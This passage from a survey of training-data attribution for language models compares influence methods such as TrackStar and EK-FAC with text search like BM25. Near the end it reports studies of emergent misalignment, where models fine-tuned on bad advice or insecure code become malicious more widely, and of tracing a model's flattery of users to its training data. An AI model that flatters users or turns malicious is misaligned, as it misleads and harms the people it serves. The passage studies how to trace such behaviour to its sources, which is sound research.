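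This second result is less certain than the first, because TracIn might have scored lower if it had ranked all 3.2 million examples instead of only the short list.

### Saturation and shared words

Akyürek and colleagues give saturation as one of two main reasons why TracIn lost on real facts and won on invented ones. Saturation occurs when a model already predicts an answer so well that further training on it has almost no effect.

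The size of the effect depends on the probability $p$ that the model gives the correct token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $p-1$. If the model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.3, the gradient is −0.7; at 0.99 it is −0.01, which is 70 times smaller. The model was pretrained on Wikipedia and may have nearly learned many of the real facts. In that case, a small update in fine-tuning would have been enough to correct a wrong top prediction, leaving little for a gradient method to detect. The pretraining data also contained many similar sentences, which could have divided the influence into shares too small to measure.

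Dividing each gradient by its norm doesn't solve the problem. The gradient of a passage is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. If the model already predicts the tokens that state the fact, they add almost nothing to the sum, and its direction depends mostly on the rest of the passage. A passage can therefore rank low because the model learned the fact from it so well.

The other reason is that a real question and a Wikipedia sentence usually spell a name the same way, which helps BM25. The invented facts removed both this advantage and most of the saturation, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

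It is also unclear whether TracIn's scores were wrong for the real facts. If the model had mostly learned a fact in pretraining, a fine-tuning sentence that restated it supported the fact but had little influence on the model, so a low score was reasonable.

### Searching a whole training corpus

Chang and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 5,415 facts and their model of 8 billion weights. In one test, the methods searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact. In the other, the methods searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus used to train the model. For search by meaning, they used Gecko, an embedding model from Google.

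| Method | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: tail-patch score | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52 | – | – |

In C4, BM25 put a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 percent. But the tail-patch score, the percentage-point rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a passage, was about two and a half times as high for TrackStar's passages as for BM25's. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts in two other ways.

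The last row of the table suggests that stating a fact is not the best way to teach it to a model. TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, against 0.52 for the labelled sentences, which state the fact. Averages over ten sentences are hard to compare because few facts have ten labelled ones, but the gap is no smaller with a single sentence per fact, at 1.90 points against 0.89.

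This is limited evidence that influential text need not state the fact. The candidate sentences in this test came from Wikipedia rather than the model's own corpus, so the scores measure how they would affect the finished model. The tail-patch score also has the bias towards gradient methods described in the previous section.

Saturation may also explain some of the gap. Chang and colleagues report scores separately for facts the model got right and facts it got wrong. The labelled sentences scored 0.32 on the facts it got right and 1.10 on the facts it got wrong, while TrackStar's scored 0.69 and 1.42. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the answer's probability having more room to rise, which gives any sentence more effect. But the labelled sentences gained more than TrackStar's did, and TrackStar's lead fell from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3.

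A likely explanation is that the model had already learned from pages stating the facts it got right, so one more such page added little. This doesn't explain everything, though, because the lead fell only from 0.37 to 0.32 percentage points.

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues sorted the ten C4 passages that TrackStar ranked highest by what they contained. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40 percent of the top passages stated the fact. About another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the names.

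Many passages seem to support a prior, meaning the model's general tendency to give a certain answer regardless of the particular subject. One example is the notice about languages that ranked highly for Présent. At least part of the answer appeared in 62 percent of the passages, and such passages could make the model more likely to give that answer for any subject.

Other passages, like the biography of the wrong Alemayehu, match a name in the question, especially when the fact is rare. For the statement that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson who married Sofia Johansdotter. For the statement that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, it was an article about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, and neither passage supports the statement it was matched to.

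Some passages only hint at the answer, and the reader has to infer it. The model correctly gave Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage reported that he was born in Amsterdam to a Dutch family. The entailment model rejected this passage because people born in Amsterdam can have other native languages, but many readers would accept it as decent evidence. The gap between support and influence therefore depends partly on how strict the standard of support is.

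A few passages look like plain errors. For the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's first result was a description of a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. Chang and colleagues often found long or repetitive passages in such cases. They suspect that many small similarities add up over a long passage, while saturation lowers the scores of better passages.

The share fell for facts whose names occur together in 10,000 passages or more, whereas it should rise with every increase in frequency if influential passages simply stated common facts more often. One possible cause is saturation, since a model learns early in training that Munich is in Germany. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Another cause is faulty questions. The dataset includes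 the prompt "City is located in the following country:", with "Finland" as the listed answer. The model answered "United States", and the top passage was about the town of Many, Louisiana.

Such faults matter to anyone trying to find out why a model was wrong. Only 7.1 percent of the passages retrieved for answers that didn't match the answer key stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct, as in the Ricky Gervais example. A developer looking for the source of a mistake will usually find only loosely related text.

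The categories of influential passage come from matching words in text that TrackStar had already ranked highly. They show which kinds of influence are plausible when a model guesses, but can't show how often the model guessed.

### Documents that teach a method

The gap is wider for questions that need some reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as calculating $(7-4)\times 7$ or the slope of a line. They sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data and ranked them for every question with EK-FAC influence functions.

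They then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. They almost never found it for the mathematical questions, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they often found a method instead. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation.

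A second result supports this. A document that strongly influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern held for three of the four combinations of task and model. Different factual questions, however, mostly had different influential documents. This makes sense if a method helps with many questions while a fact about Mount Everest helps with only one.

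Individual documents also usually had much less influence on the worked solutions to reasoning problems than on the factual answers. Ruis and colleagues measured this by dividing each influence score by the negative log-probability of the model's text, so that they could compare texts of different lengths.

The scores may exaggerate the contrast because they apply to everything the model wrote, and a worked solution contains far more than its answer. A page that contains only "21" could affect just a few tokens of a solution that also explains what to do with the brackets. But the researchers also searched for the results of the intermediate steps, and these were usually missing from the influential documents too.

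It is debatable whether a page about slopes *supports* an answer. The page gives the formula, and the answer follows from applying it to the user's two points. The judges in the George Harrison example accepted a source that required a subtraction, so they might accept this page too, but a stricter judge would want a page with the same numbers. Under the more generous standard, documents that teach a method both support the answer and contribute to it. Ordinary search would still tend to miss them, because a query with particular numbers favours pages that contain those numbers.

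### Whether the methods agree with one another

If supporting and influential documents were mostly the same, text search and influence methods should rank documents in a similar order. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested this for 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, outside embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets, producing 35 fine-tuned models, and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 random training documents from each dataset.

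Methods from different families agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy could exceed 75 percent when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only for word-based and embedding methods. The two families that ignore the model thus resembled each other more than either resembled the gradient methods, as one would expect if support and influence are different.

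The researchers also read some of the closest matches by hand. BM25 often grouped documents because they shared standard instructions, such as a request to answer as a certain kind of person. Gradient methods and embeddings grouped documents more by the kind of response. For instance, they sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about when the model's knowledge ends. The topics differ, but in both the assistant explains that it can't provide what the user wants.

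This study has no record of which documents influenced the models, so low agreement can't show which family is right. Using random documents also makes agreement harder to find, because if only a handful of the 1,000 are related to a query, most of each ranking is arbitrary. The word-based methods were unusual too, because they compared documents by their lists of similarity scores to other documents, not directly by their words.

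The gradient methods also agree with each other less than the prediction results suggest. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between the whole rankings from influence functions and simpler gradient methods, but each method's choices between two documents could be predicted well from the other's. They interpret this as agreement about which documents matter more. However, Kendall's correlation, one of the measures they used for whole rankings, is itself calculated from how often two methods order pairs of documents the same way. If they agree on 75 of 100 pairs, it is $(75-25)/100=0.5$, so a correlation near zero means that they agree on only about half the pairs.

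Prediction can be good even when the average correlation is near zero, because the researchers fitted a separate rule for each query. Each rule has one input and no constant, so it can either keep the order of a method's scores or reverse it. If a method agrees on only 25 of 100 pairs, reversing its order gives predictions that are 75 percent accurate. When both results hold, the two rankings must run in roughly opposite directions for many queries. This is a serious disagreement for data attribution, since one method would score documents as favouring an output when the other scores them as working against it.

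*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* described its similarity search as a scalable proxy for influence. The low agreement across families of methods is a reason for caution about such proxies. Schoenegger and Roth recommend that anyone replacing a method with one that needs less compute choose both from the same family.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also compares influence with a judgement of content, and has a better test of which is right. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice, starts to misbehave more widely. The researchers scored the training examples by estimated influence and by a rubric that included how wrong and how assertive the advice was. The two scores were somewhat correlated. The researchers could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour by choosing training data by influence, but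 choosing by the rubric worked less well.

So the influence scores contained something that a reading of the text had missed, but the researchers could not identify it. They also found that the most and least influential examples differed from model to model, which no method that reads only the text could reproduce. They acknowledge that errors in the estimates may explain part of that variation.

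### Predictions that follow the corpus counts

All these studies score single documents. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, instead asked how far the corpus as a whole predicts what a model will write next. For a string $x$ and a possible next token $t$, he calculated

$$p_{\text{corpus}}(t\mid x)=\frac{\text{count}(xt)}{\text{count}(x)}$$

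If a string occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "USA" follows it 150 times, then "USA" gets a probability of 0.15. A model that could represent any distribution would minimize its training loss by predicting exactly these proportions. The calculation uses only the corpus, so it doesn't depend on the model.

Izzo compared the counts with the predictions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and a public training corpus. He measured the difference by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they give probability to entirely different tokens. He sampled about 84,000 strings from the corpus, chosen to cover different lengths and frequencies. For about 20 percent of them, the distance was at most 0.0056.

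The best matches were mostly pieces of code, templates and formatting that occur many times with the same continuation, one of them more than 7 million times. For these strings, counts of the matching text predict the model's output very well, and the matching text is almost certainly the cause. But all the copies cause the output together, so searching for the single most influential document would be pointless.

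At the other extreme, some strings appear only once or twice in the corpus. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once, so their single continuation has a probability of 1 in the corpus, but the largest model assigned it a probability of almost zero. The training data contain this continuation verbatim, yet training on it hardly affected the prediction.

Other rare strings, such as those in the error reports that programs print, have predictable continuations. The models often predicted these fairly well without memorising the exact string, because they had learned the format from similar text. This resembles the Carleton model that gets the country right without having learned anything from the address page.

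Even among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model was further from the counts when the continuations were more varied, with a correlation of 0.81.

### A real difference, noise or convergence

This evidence has three possible explanations. Supporting and influential documents may really be different. They may be the same, but influence methods may be too noisy to show it. Or they may differ for weak models and overlap more as models improve.

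Noise accounts for part of the gap. As Chang and colleagues improved their gradient method step by step, it found more supporting sentences and its tail-patch scores rose. From the simplest version to TrackStar, the mean reciprocal rank on Wikipedia sentences rose from 0.064 to 0.365, and the tail-patch score from 0.35 to 0.90. There would be no reason for both to rise if supporting and influential documents were unrelated. A still better method would probably find more supporting pages. The podcast about *Happy Gilmore* is also much more likely to be an error than a cause of anything the model wrote about Cadillac.

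But the last of these improvements needs a different explanation. It gave less weight to features that all the test questions share, and it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 while the tail-patch score rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. Discounting what the questions have in common favors text about the particular fact, and such text is more likely to state that fact. Some of the agreement with search therefore comes from the researchers' choice of which influences to count as interesting.

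Noise alone doesn't explain why TrackStar's sentences had more effect than sentences that state the fact, or why influence scores were a better guide than the rubric in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. It also doesn't explain very well why documents about calculating slopes kept appearing for different slope questions, since random errors would not repeat in this way, although a consistent bias in the method could cause the repetition. A real difference between supporting and influential documents seems very likely for reasoning and for guesses about obscure subjects, but it may well be small for facts that a model has properly learned.

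The evidence that supporting and influential documents converge comes mainly from Chang and colleagues, who tested models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for larger models and later in training. But they say the two kinds of document haven't fully converged, because the sentences labelled as supporting still affected the largest model less than the ones TrackStar retrieved.

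The measured improvement is probably an underestimate, because TrackStar compresses every gradient to the same length, whatever the size of the model. Longer vectors would have helped the largest model more than the smaller ones, whose scores had begun to level off. However, larger models may simply have cleaner gradients. TrackStar would then find supporting sentences more easily in larger models even if models of every size had learned from them, and the improvement would come from better measurement rather than a change in the models.

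Newer work doesn't confirm that supporting and influential documents generally converge as models grow. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, influential documents contained the answer to 22 of 40 factual questions for the smaller model but only 12 of 40 for the larger one. This evidence is weak because the two models shared only 16 questions and each had answered half of its questions wrongly. Grosse and colleagues had earlier found that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. Sindlinger and colleagues see a similar tendency in small models for some points of grammar. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", they found more examples of related structures in the rankings as model size increased, but they trained each model only once and searched only part of the data.

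Schoenegger and Roth studied four models from one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Agreement between gradient methods and text search was low at every size and varied only slightly between models. However, these models were being trained to follow instructions, write code and solve problems, and convergence might occur only for facts.

Izzo comes closest to supporting convergence. The predictions of larger Pythia models generally matched the corpus counts more closely, and separate training runs of larger models differed less from one another. But for a large group of strings, the predictions stayed far from the counts at every model size. The trend is also uncertain for the two largest models, because the developers set their starting weights incorrectly. None of these studies repeats Chang and colleagues' measurement on larger models.

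The opposite trends may be compatible. The most useful text for learning a college's location is a page that states it, and a better model may learn more from that page and less from the word "College". The most useful text for learning to calculate slopes is an explanation or a worked example, and a better model may learn more from the procedure and less from the numbers. Influence would then shift towards supporting documents for factual questions and away from similarly worded documents for reasoning questions. This is a guess, and nobody has tested both kinds of question on the same series of models with the same method.

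Retraining could distinguish the three explanations. For each fact in a set, researchers would remove the pages that state it, the same number of influential passages that don't, or random passages, and train several new models in each case. If supporting and influential documents differ, removing the influential passages should lower the probability of the answer more than removing random ones. If influence methods are just noisy, only removing the pages that state the fact should lower it. If the two kinds of document converge as models grow, the pages that state the fact should account for more of the total effect in larger models.

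The lists of pages to remove would have to be long, because when a model guesses from the word "College", thousands of pages each contribute a little. Removing only ten of them could make a real difference that is too small to distinguish from noise.

A less demanding experiment would use invented people, half with names that suggest a nationality and half with names that don't. Researchers would include the nationalities of only some people in each half in the training data. If someone's nationality was left out, the model could answer correctly only by using the name or by luck. An accurate influence method should then return passages about other people with similar names. For someone with an uninformative name whose nationality was included, it should return the sentence that states it. If the method returned the same mixture of passages in both cases, its name matches would be weak evidence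 of how the model had reached its answers.

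## Whether influence methods find real causes

Influence methods use the model's own gradients, but they are faithful only if the documents they rank highly really produced the output.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Large networks usually meet neither condition. Developers often stop training early, to save compute or because further training would make the model worse on new text. A network with more weights than it needs also has many equally good settings, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, where the formula moves the weights towards a peak instead of a low point.

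Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix make the calculation possible again, but they change what it estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. It calls two of them errors, one from treating the effect of a deletion as linear and the other from approximating the inverse of the curvature. The other three, which it calls gaps, arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining.

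One gap is that the formula describes small movements away from the finished weights, so it is closer to continuing to train the finished model without a document than to training a new model. Suppose the page with Carleton College's address is the only page in the corpus that affects a certain weight. If the developers delete the page and continue training, the rest of the corpus won't move that weight back, so the model can still produce the address, which a new model trained without the page would not have learned.

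Damping causes another gap because it acts as a penalty on moving the weights away from their trained values. With a damping constant of 1, a weight along which the loss has a curvature of 100 moves by 1/101 of its gradient instead of 1/100, which is almost no change. If the curvature is 0.01, the weight moves by 0.99 times its gradient instead of 100 times, about a hundredth of the distance. A fact that few documents mention probably depends on directions with little curvature, so damping may hide the sources of rare facts in particular.

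The last gap comes from unfinished training. Suppose the three-number model, trained on 1, 2 and 6, stopped when its prediction was 2 instead of 3. If a developer deletes the 2 and trains to the end, the prediction rises to 3.5. Finishing training without deleting anything would have raised it to 3, so only 0.5 of the increase is due to the deletion. Bae and colleagues regard the rest as a nuisance, and they think influence functions, which leave it out, are arguably more useful here than retraining.

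Allowing for all three gaps gives a new target, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For trained weights $\hat\theta$ and a document $s$, it is the set of weights that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac{1}{n}L(s,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training document $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The PBRF therefore makes the model worse at predicting $s$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

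To compare the targets, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the influence estimates had these correlations with the actual changes in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
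| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, correlations up to about 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so most of the figures for retraining are consistent with no relationship. The estimates did match retraining for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the formula's assumptions. In a small language model, most of the discrepancy came from unfinished training.

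Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one intended, and that these estimates are good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. They are less useful for finding where a model learned a fact. Saturation affects influence estimates and the PBRF as it does the tail-patch score, so a page that the model has learned almost perfectly scores near zero even if the model learned the fact there. The score correctly measures how sensitive the finished model is to the page, but it misses the page's role in teaching the model the fact.

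### Effects that change from run to run

Retraining is an imperfect standard too, because its results vary by chance, sometimes even when the starting weights and the order of the documents are fixed. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated part of a model's training from the same saved state, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to noise from dividing the work among many processors.

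One document among millions usually has a much smaller effect than this. Suppose that removing a page raises the loss on a sentence by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005, which would barely distinguish it from zero, takes 800 runs with the page and 800 without it. The true leave-one-out effect of most documents in a large corpus will therefore remain unknown.

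Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error. If $f$ is the loss that a run on some training set produces and $\hat f$ is a method's prediction of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term on the right. The other term is the variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose studying a single model. They fix every random choice in training, so the same data always produce the same weights. There is then only one answer to how the model would have behaved if a given page had been left out of its training data.

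A definite answer may still be a poor explanation. Deleting any document slightly changes every later training step. If training magnifies such changes, deleting a soup recipe could change "USA" to "Canada" in the Carleton sentence. The recipe would then be a cause in the sense that the sentence would have been different without it, but nobody would call it a source. Averaging over many runs removes such accidents, but the result no longer describes the model that wrote the sentence. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the worst of the problem by requiring smooth training, in which doubling the change to a document's weight about doubles the change in the result.

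### When many documents state the same fact

Redundancy would be a problem even without chance. Suppose the three-number example, with its query value of 5, contains a second 6.

| Training data | Removed | Prediction before | Prediction after | Rise in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | the 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.125 |
| 1, 2, 6, 6 | one 6 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 1, 2, 6, 6 | both 6s | 3.75 | 1.5 | 5.34 |

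The second 6 adds no new information, yet each 6 now seems to matter less than a third as much. Their separate effects add up to 2.44, less than half the effect of removing both. The influence formula is even further off, giving 0.70 for each 6 and 1.41 for the pair.

If a thousand documents state a fact and any hundred of them would have been enough to teach it, every leave-one-out effect is zero, and it isn't obvious which group to consider instead. The thousand documents together are a cause, but so are the thousand plus any number of irrelevant ones. Looking for the smallest group whose removal changes the answer doesn't identify a single group, since removing any 901 of the thousand would change it. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the credit among the documents. It credits each document with the change it makes when added to the training set, averaged over every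 order in which the documents could be added. With five pages, any one of which is enough, each page comes first in a fifth of the orders and gets a fifth of the credit. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one page. It also requires so much retraining that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe it as impractical even for small models.

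*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a group of training pages by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes when the group is left out of training. This can detect that five pages matter together when none matters alone. However, if leaving out a group changed the model from 90 percent sure of "USA" to 90 percent sure of "Canada", the model would be no more uncertain, so the score could miss the groups that matter most to someone looking for the source of a mistake.

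When training data contain repeated content, researchers making a causal claim have to specify whether it concerns one document, a particular group of documents, or a share of the credit.

Yu and colleagues used their invented functions to measure how repetition affects existing methods. For a model with 4 billion weights, they measured recall, the share of the $N$ documents about a function that a method ranked in its top $N$. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's. In another task, the model learned made-up rules for sorting objects into queues, and no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25 performed well throughout, helped by the unusual names.

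The low scores might seem justified, since each of 50 similar documents has little effect alone. But Yu and colleagues found that much of the problem was in the calculation. Only a few tokens in a document teach the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The loss function makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, is

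$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the negative log-odds, another measure of how badly the model predicts the token. The factor $1-p$ causes the saturation described earlier. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by computing gradients from the log-odds. In one document about a sorting rule, the highest scores then moved from the names of objects to the words that give the outcome, and the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

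In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30, using the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks, the combination improved the six tested methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

They then checked the change by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model, and measuring how many facts it lost from the older set of real facts that Akyürek and colleagues built. At the largest number of removals, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. Making both changes increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 percent for the gradient product, though choosing the top tokens made little difference on these facts.

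The better scores did identify more important documents. But the influence formula requires the gradient of the loss used in training, which was the ordinary loss, so the change that improved the results also departs from the derivation that is supposed to justify them. It probably works because it counteracts saturation.

### Splitting the corpus by what it teaches

Invented facts make the source certain but the training data artificial. Sindlinger and colleagues used ordinary text and created the certainty by training two models:

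1. They chose a property, either a point of grammar or a fact, and split the corpus into the sentences that have it and the rest.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the rest alone.
3. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the removed sentences should have made the difference for these.
4. They ranked training sentences by their influence on each question and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

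They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three influence methods. GradSim compares compressed gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar uses the corrections described earlier, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction. The rankings covered samples of about 5 million sentences.

Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model was right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Removing the relevant sentences worked well as a test. For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86 percent to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the larger corpora, accuracy after the removal stayed well above chance only for sentences such as "There are few cars", perhaps because the filter had missed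 some examples.

For the rankings, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong sentence of the pair from its influence on the right one. This cancels most of what the two have in common. The best influence method did as follows:

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property | Compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | better |
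| Words that need a negation | up to 51% | better |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | much worse (BM25: 100%) |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | up to 35% | better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | better |

K-FAC was best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall. The comparison with BM25 reflects the subtraction as much as the methods. In the reflexive pair, subtraction leaves only the pronoun, which is an ideal search term. For a fact, subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", so BM25 no longer searches for "Paris". BM25 did much better on facts when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

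For facts, the difficulty began before the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names occur together at least ten times in the corpus, 3,221 of them in Wikipedia. They removed every sentence that contained both names of a fact the full model had learned, and sentences with only one of the names unless that name was very common. A model trained without these sentences scored only 3.2 points below the full model's 20.5 percent. The full model knew 261 facts that the other model didn't, but 3.2 points is only about 103 facts, so the model trained on less relevant text must have known about 158 facts that the full model didn't. Sindlinger and colleagues think the removal also eliminated competing answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model may answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

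Chance is another possible explanation. The two models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some of the 261 facts might therefore change between two runs on identical data, and for those facts a faithful method need not rank the removed sentences highly.

Only a handful of the 5 million sentences were relevant, so a top ten in which even a quarter are relevant is far better than chance. For the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, while 19 percent mentioned both. For grammar, most of the remaining sentences were related to the question. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself". These sentences look like plausible causes, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without them to check.

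### Removing indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 points of grammar. They trained five small models, with 67 million weights each, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked all the sentences with EK-FAC. From the sentences that did not directly contain the construction being tested, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained again with the same starting weights and the same order of sentences.

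In all 15 cases and all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. The additional fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences mainly affected their own construction rather than grammar in general. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for another construction's.

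This is good evidence that influence methods find real causes in text that a search for the construction would miss. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also did less damage, although word matching is a weak baseline for grammar. More surprisingly, in the five cases where the corpus had enough direct examples to test, removing 60,000 sentences that directly contain the construction did less damage than removing the indirect ones. This may be because many other direct examples remained.

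As with any group removal, many of the 60,000 sentences may have had no effect. Dai and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that the scores predict how large the effect of removal will be. The biggest falls tended to be for constructions the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the models were right only 31 percent of the time before any removal, which is worse than guessing. In such cases, the removed sentences may have affected the models' grammar less than their reactions to the test's artificial sentences. The experiment took 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though its models were more than a hundred times smaller than the one Chang and colleagues studied.

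Nadkarni and colleagues tested the indirect causes of factual knowledge without using influence methods. For OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, they found facts that each model first got right at a particular point early in training. They then went back to an earlier saved state, replaced some of the documents that came next, and retrained to the same point.

After every document that contained both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, was replaced, the models still learned the facts, but less well. Their accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the learning completely. This affected 17 to 44 percent of the documents in a batch, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Some of what teaches a model that Paris is in France must therefore be in documents that mention only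 one of the two, or in earlier batches. Influence rankings full of documents that mention only one name, like K-FAC's for Wikipedia, may be more accurate than they look.

In the same study, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highly for science and general knowledge questions, and accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points. Replacing the documents that an embedding search ranked highly lowered accuracy by 4 to 30 points. A method that ignores the model can therefore find documents the model learned from. The models still scored far higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer, so search also missed much of what they learned from. The study did not test an influence method, so whether one would have found more is unknown.

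### Choosing what to explain

An influence method can also accurately measure the wrong quantity. The loss on a model's reply depends on every token, so it reflects the reply's style, its length and the words it repeats from the question. A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users may find that the documents that best explain one flattering reply about poetry are about poetry rather than flattery.

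Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a measure of the behaviour itself. They first find a direction $v$ in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a concept such as flattery or malice. Their score is then

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(s)$$

where $f_v(q)$ is the strength of the concept in the model's hidden state for the query $q$. Only the left-hand gradient differs from the usual formula. The result depends on how well the direction captures the concept, and somebody has to know which concept to look for.

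They tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half bad in some narrow way, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They removed the highest-ranked examples, trained again and had a language model grade how malicious the new model's answers were. Their method changed the 7-billion-weight model's malice the most on all four datasets, and they report largely the same pattern for flattery and for the other model.

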